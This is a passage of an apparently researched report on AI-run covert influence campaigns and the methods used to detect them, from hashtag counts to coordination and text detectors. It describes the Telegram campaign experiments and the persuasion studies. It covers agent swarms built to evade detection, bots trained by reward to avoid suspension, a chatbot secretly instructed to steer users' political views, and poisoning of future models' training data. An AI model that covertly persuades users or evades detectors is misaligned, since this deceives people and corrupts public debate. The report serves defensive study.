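Meta reported in August 2026 that AI was now "embedded within automated systems that can produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human involvement. That month it exposed an Iranian operation on Facebook and Instagram. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026) reports that dozens of fake accounts posed as American citizens and used AI to make political posts and memes. If 50 accounts each posted ten times a day, they would produce 500 posts daily, far too few to stand out in American political discussion unless they all used one obscure hashtag.

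In September, the New York Times reported that groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts. According to the Jerusalem Post's article on the investigation, the groups built the agents on Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false information about politics and current events. US officials described this as one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. American intelligence agencies and cybersecurity experts traced the accounts to the groups.

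IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run accounts that discussed Israel's approaching election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. Its AI agents commented on other people's posts to boost engagement, which Sellek said had little success.

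Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said the work was "defensive research and testing" to learn how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and how to detect them. Posting on both sides fits an experiment, but it also fits a commercial service that works for any client, like the Turkish trend sellers who promoted the governing party and the opposition equally. Even if the work was an experiment, it put comments from fake people into a real election debate.

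The influence score from the 2019 Indian study also cannot detect a campaign that posts on both sides, because the favourable and unfavourable uses of a hashtag cancel out, as they do when two rival campaigns run at once. If 1,000 accounts each posted ten times a day with one of Netanyahu's hashtags, with half of the posts favourable and half unfavourable, the influence score would not change. The popularity score would rise, but a fierce argument between real supporters and opponents would raise it too.

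The split does not need to be exactly even. In the earlier example with ten hashtags, the influence score had a standard deviation of about 1,580, so an alarm set at three standard deviations required a change of about 4,740. The campaign's 10,000 posts would not trigger the alarm as long as neither side received more than about 74 per cent of them. IntelEye's split is not public. If its comments carried no hashtags, which is common in replies, neither score would have changed.

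### Fake videos before the US midterms

Russian operations also produced fake news videos before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) describes some that bore the logos of the New York Times or ABC News and falsely claimed that celebrities had taken money to support the Democrats. In some of these videos, celebrities such as Julia Roberts appeared to discuss the claims. Gordon links the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation operation that uses deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people.

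Bloomberg separately reported that another Russian operation, Matryoshka, had spread AI-made election videos whose view counts showed signs of inflation. Their true audience is unknown. As in Malaysia, the apparent inflation was in views, which hashtag counts don't measure, so a video with a million fake views adds only one post to the count.

Some of the videos did carry a distinctive hashtag, #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and a sudden rise in its use could have led an investigator to them. But American partisans write slogans like this without help from Russia, so the hashtag would have been a reason to look at the videos rather than evidence of a campaign. The forged logos and faces in the videos are much better evidence of one.

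A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election. Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated the same story so that it seemed independently confirmed. The Kenyan operator was already posting about the 2027 general election.

### Malicious AI swarms

Some researchers expect campaigns that need far less human direction than these. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five abilities. The table gives the closest documented example of each:

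| Ability of a swarm | Closest documented example |
|---|---|
| Keeps persistent identities and a memory | The MEK-linked operators' shared agent, which stored instructions, banned words and approved sources in memory files |
| Works towards a shared goal while varying tone and content | LKM's rewriting of one news story for audiences with opposite politics |
| Adapts in real time to people's responses | The same MEK-linked agent, which impersonated an activist in live chats with his contacts |
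| Needs little human oversight | The Bangladeshi operator's program, which produced stories in fixed batches and queued videos months ahead |
| Operates across platforms | The agents that opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok |

None of these operations clearly had all five. The MEK-linked group had an agent with a long memory, but a committee approved its content. The Bangladeshi program ran with little supervision, but it repeated the same routine whatever viewers did. The agents in the New York Times investigation come closest because they opened accounts and coordinated messages, but it is unclear how much they adjusted to responses. In IntelEye's case, nine out of ten accounts did not work.

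Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues distinguish AI swarms from two simpler arrangements, people using AI to produce content and centrally managed networks of invented personas. Most documented cases fit one of these simpler arrangements. The researchers found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of humans and AI to come first. However, agents are improving quickly, and open-source models let operators try to run such swarms without a commercial provider's permission.

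A successful swarm of AI agents would be harder to detect with hashtag counts than any campaign in this section. Older campaigns repeat a message to push it into people's feeds, which raises volume. In a swarm, each agent could join a different conversation and write something suited to it, so the posts would be spread too thinly to change any one count. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect that varied language and posting times would also help a swarm evade software that looks for suspiciously similar accounts. They still recommend constant monitoring for such patterns because it would make attacks harder, but warn that operators could train agents to imitate a real grassroots movement.

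The same paper describes "LLM grooming", a type of campaign that does not use hashtags and may not need human readers. Swarm operators flood the web with text so that future AI models will learn from it. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network appears to be an example, with duplicate articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit.

### How investigators found these campaigns

AI companies' own records exposed most of the operations that used Claude or ChatGPT. Six of the eight Anthropic cases in the table began with the company's own investigations or automated detection. The other two began with tips. One came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, and the other came from OpenAI, which had noticed the Kenyan operator's activity on its own service. OpenAI uncovered the Burke Institute campaign by following a trail from a few AI-written posts.

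AI companies can see what operators ask for, which the public cannot. Iranian users of Anthropic's models named their institutions and roles in conversation and put official branding on their documents. Several operators, including those behind Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines, had ChatGPT write or edit reports for their superiors. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) concerns two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes work reports that revealed how operators tried to avoid discovery. These operators had also asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically.

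AI companies can also act early. Social media platforms see a campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic told reporters that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", according to the radio station WDBO. This helps explain the small audiences in many cases. OpenAI found that tweets from accounts posing as Latinos for an Iranian operation in 2025 typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. The main X account in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), a Russian case, had 172 followers, and none of its posts received more than four retweets. Some of these campaigns might have grown if nobody had stopped them, though others may simply have been bad.

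Public cases are a skewed sample because they include only campaigns that somebody caught and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. The sample also over-represents operators who use commercial services, because a company that provides a model through its own website can read the logs, but nobody outside an operation can read the logs of a model running on the operation's own computers.

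Suppose, for illustration, that 50 campaigns use commercial services and 50 run models on their own machines. If investigators catch 40 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second, the public hears of 22 campaigns, 20 of which (91 per cent) used commercial services. Anyone who took the public cases as typical would wrongly conclude that operators rarely run their own models.

Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* summarises a report about an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which ran AI models on its own machines. OpenAI learned about it because someone uploaded status reports to ChatGPT for help with editing. If that person had used one of the operation's own models, OpenAI would not have seen the reports or discovered the operation.

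Quiet campaigns are probably underrepresented too. In an earlier case, Anthropic found a campaign that used Claude to decide how more than 100 political personas should engage with other users. The campaign aimed for steady contact rather than viral posts, and the personas sometimes used humour to deflect accusations that they were bots. Software Plaza reports that Anthropic's researchers considered this approach harder to detect than short bursts of activity.

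The selection problem limits what researchers can learn about hashtag counts from these cases. None of the AI companies' investigations began with an unusual count, but the companies had better evidence and did not need to look for one. Their investigations show that other methods work, but not how many campaigns a count would have caught. To find out, researchers could take the lists of accounts that companies publish or share after an investigation, collect the accounts' posts before the platforms delete them, and measure how much those posts added to each hashtag's count. They would also need counts for organic hashtags from the same weeks, to see how often a threshold that caught the campaigns would raise a false alarm.

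## Experiments on detecting AI-written campaigns

Researchers can measure how many campaigns a detection method misses by writing campaigns themselves, hiding them among real or simulated posts and checking how many the method finds. Most detectors in these experiments use the wording of posts or similarities between accounts. Counting happens only after software has picked out the suspicious posts.

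### Judging one message at a time

People are poor judges of whether AI wrote a post. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 people to tell bots from humans in discussion threads, and most did badly (*Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*). Some readers felt uneasy about AI-written posts even though they couldn't identify them reliably.

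Software can do much better under the right conditions. A text detector is a classifier, like a bot detector, but it is trained on human and AI-written posts instead of accounts. Many researchers build theirs on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. *When Detection Fails* (2025) compared eight detection methods on social media posts from four standard language models and four fine-tuned ones, which had been trained further on human writing. A RoBERTa detector was up to 99 per cent accurate on text from the standard models, but significantly less accurate on text from the fine-tuned models, which was closer to human writing. This happened even though the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of text, which is easier than searching a platform for the output of an unknown model.

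Very short comments are also hard to classify, because they look much the same whoever writes them. For *A Hybrid Approach Combining Network Analysis and Deep Learning*, Badami, Mateos and colleagues (2026) collected comments on the Instagram accounts of the three main party leaders during Britain's 2024 general election. They trained RoBERTa on a collection of ChatGPT text to detect AI writing. Because most of the Instagram comments were short, they combined this detector with two classifiers trained on features of known bots and fake accounts, and took a weighted vote of the three.

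Badami and colleagues concluded that bots were present but did not dominate the discussion, and suggested that the bots' operators preferred subtle influence to open manipulation. The data do not support that suggestion. One would also expect a modest number of bots if nobody were running a campaign, and the researchers had no list of known bots to check the vote against.

Newer language models may improve detectors as well as AI-written posts. According to the survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), detectors that use large language models may find 6 to 10 percentage points more of their targets than older ones. The survey describes these results as preliminary and leaves open how well detectors handle realistic proportions of AI text, changes over time and opponents who adapt.

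### Counting the posts that look AI-written

A detector that often misjudges single posts can still help judge thousands of them together. Researchers at the University of Münster and their colleagues reached this idea after an older method failed. That method sorts incoming posts into groups by similarity and follows how the groups develop. In 2022 Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues used the freely available model GPT-Neo to write campaigns that matched the patterns of a real stream of posts, and the campaigns escaped detectors of this kind (*Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*).

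In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues then tried classifying each message as human or artificial and tracking the results over time. They found that even a weak classifier can reveal a campaign if enough artificial content appears at once.

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) embedded GPT-generated messages in real streams of posts and tested several detectors on single messages. RoBERTa did best. He then combined its results by time, to find hours or days with unusually many AI-written posts; by user, to find accounts that post mostly AI text; and by topic, to find topics that attract AI text. On planted campaigns, this revealed clear patterns of what he calls micro-campaigns, small bursts of coordinated AI-written posts.

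Volume still matters in this method, but it is the volume of posts that a detector has already judged to be AI-written. An invented example shows the difference. A hashtag normally gets 2,000 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 500. A detector flags 90 per cent of AI-written posts and 5 per cent of human ones:

| Day | Posts | Posts flagged as AI-written | Share flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
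| Ordinary day, all posts human | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Campaign adds 200 AI-written posts | 2,200 | 280 | 12.7 |
| Televised debate, no campaign | 6,000 | 300 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary day, a tenth of genuine users write with AI | 2,000 | 270 | 13.5 |

The raw count is 0.4 standard deviations above normal on the day of the campaign, too little to notice, and 8 standard deviations above normal on the day of the debate. The number of flagged posts is also higher on the day of the debate. Only the share of flagged posts distinguishes the campaign from the debate, because a debate leads more people to post without changing how they write.

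The last row shows the weakness of the share, which rises when ordinary people start using chatbots to write or translate their posts. The share alone can't distinguish these people from a campaign. Grouping posts by user helps a little because it shows whether the AI text comes from a few accounts or many, but someone who polishes every post with a chatbot would still look suspicious.

The same problem limits the search for a campaign spread thinly over many topics. In the earlier example of 5,000 posts a day over 500 such topics, the campaign would raise the share of flagged posts across all topics combined from 5.0 to 5.4 per cent. With a million posts, chance alone would almost never produce that rise. But an increase of only half a percentage point in the proportion of genuine posts written with AI would have the same effect.

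Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election. He found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity among users, in particular time windows and on emerging topics. The planted campaigns show that the method can find campaigns of the type Grimme built, but the election findings can't be checked the same way, because nobody knows which posts AI wrote or which users were working together. The growth could come from covert campaigns, from voters who took up chatbots that year, or from both. The findings are a reason to examine particular accounts and topics, but they don't show how much of the activity was organised.

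### How coordination detection works

Coordination detection looks for accounts that resemble each other more than independent people's accounts would, regardless of who or what wrote the posts. *It’s not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter*, an article from the research institute GESIS on Russian and Iranian campaigns, describes agents who impersonated very different characters but copied and pasted similar messages in the #OscarsSoWhite debate. Comparing the accounts as a group reveals this similarity, which may not show when each is examined alone.

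Suppose that accounts A and B each post 20 times a day for two weeks, or 280 times in total. Neither rate is unusual. An investigator divides each day into 720 slots of two minutes. If the accounts chose their slots independently, they would coincide about

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{720} \approx 0.56$$

times a day, or 8 times in two weeks. The investigator finds that they coincided 60 times. People do sleep, so suppose both accounts post only during the same 12 hours. The expected number then doubles to about 16, which is still far below 60.

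The investigator also finds 56 occasions when A and B posted the same link within an hour of each other. To know whether that is a lot, the investigator needs to allow for how much each account posts. A common measure is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i \, n_j}}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of matching posts by accounts $i$ and $j$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are their total posts. For A and B it is 56 divided by 280, or 0.2. Two large news outlets that each published 2,800 posts and shared 280 links would have five times as many matches but a score of only 0.1. Without the division, the news outlets would look more suspicious than A and B, because volume misleads here just as it does with hashtags.

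A and B can have a high score for innocent reasons. Two fans of the same football club may both post when it gets a goal, and two activists may share every article from one newspaper. The investigator therefore has to compare A and B with other accounts that post about the same subjects, and look for groups rather than a single pair.

The method worked well on campaigns run by people. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in campaigns from several continents. It suggests that people who work for a campaign, unlike members of a real grassroots movement, lack personal commitment to the cause, so they put little effort into giving each account its own personality, and their employers have limited ability to make them try harder.

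Fluent AI text weakens that explanation, because a model can write in many voices with almost no extra effort. Varied wording removes identical text, the clearest sign of the Indian tweet banks and the #OscarsSoWhite agents. It does not directly affect shared links or timing, but these signals only help when a campaign's accounts share links or post in unison. It affects similarity of meaning least, because the accounts have to push the same message to serve their purpose, however they phrase it.

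### Campaigns planted in Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested these expectations with data from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They then planted campaigns in a copy of the data.

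Each campaign consisted of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. The language model Qwen2.5 wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each channel, in the voice of a real one and in reaction to the news. Each channel also published one or four posts a day that pushed the campaign's message, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid. Antonakaki and Ioannidis made 20 versions of the campaign, which varied in wording, timing, language, size and use of links, and generated each version three times.

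They tested five detectors, scoring each by how often it ranked a campaign channel above an organic one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In the table, a clear trace means that the campaign did what the detector looks for, such as reusing a link or repeating its message several times a day:

| Signal | Clear trace (%) | Weak or no trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100 | 36 to 53 |
| Same link within an hour | 100 | About 50 |
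| Posts in the same two minutes | 95 to 97 | 42 to 54 |
| Similar words | 86 to 93 | 63 to 81 |
| Similar meaning | 100 | 87 to 94 |

Detectors based on identical text, links and timing each worked only on the type of campaign they were designed for. The detector based on similar meaning was much more robust. It uses a model to turn each post into a list of numbers, much as the Indian study did with hashtags, and the model gives a Russian sentence and its English translation similar numbers. It found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

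The detector's 87 to 94 per cent for quieter campaigns, though high, would not have helped an analyst much. With one campaign post per channel a day, the ten highest-scoring channels included an average of one campaign channel in the easier case and a total of one across three runs in the harder case. The campaign channels ranked above most organic channels but below the organic channels that most resembled each other, such as news aggregators that relay reports from the same agencies.

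To catch 80 per cent of the channels in the harder case, the detector also had to flag 16.6 per cent of organic ones. If the campaign had ten channels and there were 195 organic ones, that would be about 8 correct alarms and 32 false ones. The false alarms fell unevenly across political groups:

| Organic channels | Wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30 |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29 |
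| Aligned with Iran | 27 |
| Pro-Russian | 16 |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2 |
| Israeli | 0 |

The bias depended on the detector. During the war between Israel and Iran, the detector that looked for similar words wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent), though the sample was small. A platform that removed accounts on such evidence would silence some political communities far more than others.

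Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a detector based on volume or bursts alone. An earlier paper of theirs, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), combined bursts of posting with three features of the text in a single score, so it does not isolate the effect of bursts either. In the Telegram data, a volume threshold low enough to detect a small campaign on any other day would also have flagged 13 June 2025, the first day of the war, when organic messages jumped to 10,201. On a typical day that summer, the 195 channels published about 1,000 messages on the conflict, and a campaign of ten channels with four posts each would have added 40, or 4 per cent.

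Raw counts also failed in coordination detectors. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first counted similar posts without dividing by each channel's output, large organic channels ranked above the campaign, because outlets that cover the same events publish similar posts. One in ten forwarded messages appeared within about two minutes of the original, so near-simultaneous posting is weak evidence of coordination by itself.

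### When the other posts are AI-written too

The study's simulation, also called TeleTwin, contains 100 AI agents, each modelled on a real channel's posts from March to May 2025. The agents read a feed of recent messages, including real ones from official and state media, and decide what to post or forward. Nobody told them about the June war, but their daily volume of posts on the conflict followed the real volume closely, with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simple statistical model. They still underreacted on the first day, when their posts on the conflict rose 2.2-fold while posts by the real channels rose 10.6-fold.

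All five detectors failed in the simulation. The detector based on similar meaning had found the same sort of campaign perfectly in real data, but here it ranked campaign channels above organic ones only about 60 per cent of the time. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign, it had to wrongly flag 62 to 72 of the 120 organic channels.

The main cause was that the organic agents resembled one another. They all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news, so the typical organic channel's similarity score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first experiment (about 45 a day instead of 10), which diluted their message, but Antonakaki and Ioannidis think this mattered much less.

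Real users don't all rely on one model, so the result is a poor guide to how well detectors will work on Telegram. It does point to a risk that genuine posts will grow more alike as more people write them with AI, which would make a campaign harder to distinguish from them. A rise in ordinary AI use would hide a campaign from Grimme's method in a similar way.

The simulation also produced a type of false alarm that real data could not have revealed. Between 10 and 15 organic agents repeated the campaign's claims in their own words when they could see its posts, and none did when they could not. The detector wrongly flagged some of the agents that repeated the claims as members of the campaign. A detector that looks for similar meaning can therefore mistake people influenced by a campaign for its members.

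### Accounts run by language models

Another approach is to judge the whole account, as Botometer does, but with features chosen to detect AI. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined details from an account's profile, the sequence of its actions and the results of two AI-text detectors.

The sequence has an O for each original post, an R for each repost and a P for each reply. An account that alternates between posting and reposting produces OROROROR, which a compression program stores in very little space because it repeats. A person's sequence is usually less regular and compresses less, so the size of the compressed file measures how mechanical an account's behaviour is. The AI-text detectors score every tweet, and the program records each account's average, highest and lowest scores, how much they vary, and the share of tweets with high scores. Because such detectors make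 mistakes, the team treats their results as supporting evidence, not proof.

TRACE-Bot was 98.46 per cent accurate on one set of accounts and 97.50 per cent on another. Both figures come from favourable conditions. One set, Fox8-23, takes its AI-run accounts from the carelessly run fox8 botnet and its human accounts from older collections, three of which date from 2017 to 2019. TRACE-Bot uses the date an account was opened as a feature, so it could partly have learned to tell old collections from new ones. The bots in the other set, BotSim-24, come from a simulation.

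If 1 per cent of a platform's accounts were AI-run and the program correctly classified 98 per cent of AI-run accounts and 98 per cent of other accounts, only about a third of the accounts it flagged would be AI-run.

### People and software against adaptive bots

Detectors learn from past bots, but operators can change how their bots behave. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied bots that adapt continuously, using data from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a platform built to resemble ordinary social media. Its 305 accounts belonged to 225 recruits and 80 bots, but only 86 of the recruits took an active part.

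The bots ran four campaigns, on the US government's response to COVID-19, a wealth tax, public health insurance and genetically modified food. The software controlling them was trained through rewards and penalties, a method called reinforcement learning. It gained points when bots attracted human followers or made people's posts more favourable to the campaign, and lost points when the platform's bot detector suspended an account.

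At the end of each day, participants reported the accounts they suspected of being bots. La Gatta and colleagues scored the reports with the F1 measure, which combines precision, $P$, with the share of bots found, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A perfect score is 1. Reporting all 305 accounts as bots would find every bot with a precision of 26 per cent and give a score of 0.42.

| Group | Participants | F1 |
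|---|---|---|
| Men | 65 | 0.454 |
| Women | 21 | 0.435 |
| Under 35 | 61 | 0.344 |
| 35 or over | 25 | 0.570 |
| Native English speakers | 49 | 0.516 |
| Other speakers | 37 | 0.153 |
| Bachelor's degree or below | 14 | 0.542 |
| Master's degree or above | 72 | 0.068 |

Several groups therefore did worse than someone who reported everybody. Participants aged 35 or over had the highest score. Native English speakers did far better than other speakers, and La Gatta and colleagues suggest that the native speakers may have known more about the American policies under discussion. The gap between education levels is hard to believe. If the scores were averages of individual results, the scores by sex would imply an overall average of about 0.45, but the scores by education would imply about 0.15. The scores may instead describe each group's pooled reports, but the education gap rests on 14 people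 and deserves little weight either way.

Combining people's reports with the predictions of AI detectors identified bots better than either did alone. People and software can make different mistakes, since a reader may notice an odd reply that a program has no feature for, and a program can check thousands of accounts that no reader would think to report. Readers on a real platform would have a harder task than the participants, who knew to look for bots, could earn bonuses for accuracy, and were on a platform where about a quarter of the accounts were bots.

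### Comparing the signals

All of these experiments relied on posts, profiles and reports. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think that telling a campaign apart from the people it has persuaded will take other evidence, such as an account's history and the direction of influence. Platforms hold much of that evidence, along with login records that outsiders never see. AI companies hold the requests that operators typed, and those requests exposed most of the published campaigns.

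The table compares these sources of evidence with the hashtag measures from earlier sections:

| Signal | What it needs | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw volume | Counts for a topic and a record of its normal range | Campaigns that add little to any one topic, and those without the hashtag or phrase | Debates, scandals and other news |
| Influence score | Hashtags sorted by candidate and labelled favourable or unfavourable | Posts without hashtags, and campaigns that post on both sides | Genuine surges of praise or criticism |
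| Text detectors | The text of posts, and training examples similar to what operators produce | Campaigns written by people, very short posts and text from unfamiliar models | Ordinary people who write with AI |
| Coordination detection | Texts, links and times of posts from many accounts over days or weeks | Quiet campaigns, and accounts that act alone | Aggregators, activists and people the campaign has persuaded |
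| Account records held by platforms and AI companies | Logins, connections, payments or requests to a model, which outsiders usually can't obtain | Operations that use another company's service or their own computers | Unconnected people who share a network or device |

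## Whether volume says anything about persuasion

Finding a covert campaign does not show that it changed anyone's mind. To persuade people, its posts have to reach them and change what they believe or do. Hashtag counts measure neither reach nor persuasion. Researchers have measured both by linking surveys to people's Twitter feeds and by running experiments.

### Russian tweets in the 2016 US election

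Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the 2016 election. To see whether the posts had an effect, they surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts from each person's feed. They counted every post in a feed as an exposure because they could not tell whether the person had read it.

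About 15 people, 1 per cent of the sample, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10 per cent of the sample accounted for 98 per cent. These were mostly people with little need of persuasion. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Ordinary political content also swamped the campaign, even in its busiest month:

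| Source of posts | Average posts per person per day, last month of the campaign |
|---|---|
| National news media | 106 |
| US politicians | 35 |
| Russian accounts | 4 |

The number of accounts was a poor guide even to exposure, because 1 per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian content in people's feeds.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in voting. They estimated the change in the vote among these users at 0.18 points against Donald Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

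The upper end of that interval, 0.78 points, is close to Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin, but it applies only to Twitter users, who made up about a fifth of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a shift of that size among them would have moved the whole vote by about 0.16 points.

This is good evidence that the tweets did not decide the election by persuading the people who saw them, but weaker evidence about covert campaigns in general. Exposure was not randomly assigned. A few people who already favoured Trump accounted for most of it, so a campaign that reached undecided voters might have had a different result. The study also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the hacking of political opponents.

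### How persuasive AI can be in conversation

The Russian accounts mostly broadcast the same posts to everyone. A language model can argue with one person at a time, and experiments show that it does this very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after an AI or a human tried to persuade them by text chat. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

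| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

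The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later.

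### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when an AI has to wait for an opening. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters in three US states and paid them to use it. After four weeks they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

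- The stealth group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The control group used the chatbot without these instructions.
- The open group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

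| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote (points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The 0.034 comes from a more precise measure that combines three questions, and it is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

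Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across the subject of basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the team added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news and suggested financial topics on its home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

Lack of reach explains only part of the weak result. The effect on a whole group is roughly

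$$\text{effect on the group} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

The secret instructions raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who saw it, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The tenfold gap therefore comes from a factor of about two in reach and about five in persuasion among those reached. The hints contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

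Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. The researchers questioned the open group straight after its conversation, but many people in the stealth group had last encountered the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open effect. That estimate is less reliable because it compares people according to what they chose to talk about, but it fits the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

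The hints also made people in the stealth group slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. Someone running a fake account has no customers to lose and can raise politics with anyone, but has to get strangers to keep talking.

### Persuasion that leaves no posts

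None of the conversations in these experiments added a post to any hashtag. An invented constituency with 100,000 voters shows how badly volume and effect can disagree. It borrows the shifts that Velez and colleagues measured and the size of the Indian campaign for #ModiMeinHaiDum:

| Campaign | People reached | Votes changed | Posts with a hashtag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open private conversations, 21 points each | 5,000 | 1,050 | 0 |
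| Stealth hints from a chatbot, 1 point each | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hashtag campaign that persuades nobody | Unknown | 0 | 46,000 |

A detector based on counts would flag only the campaign that had no effect. Talking openly to one voter in twenty would change about as many votes as hinting to every voter for eight weeks, if the election came soon afterwards. If the effect of the open conversations faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 150 of the 1,050 votes would remain changed months later.

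The figures probably overstate the effect of both private campaigns. Few voters have strong views on basic income, so opinions about a well-known candidate should be harder to move. The operator would also have to find 5,000 people willing to argue with a stranger or a machine. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 per cent.

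Influence can also reach people through a chatbot whose owner has no part in the campaign. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. A count of posts could include the video but not the answers that people received in private.

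Investigators need a different method to look for persuasion by chatbots. Velez and colleagues suggest repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. This would work for a chatbot that anyone can use, but it would not reveal private messages from a fake activist, such as those the MEK-linked operators sent.

### Cheaper posts and a changed conversation

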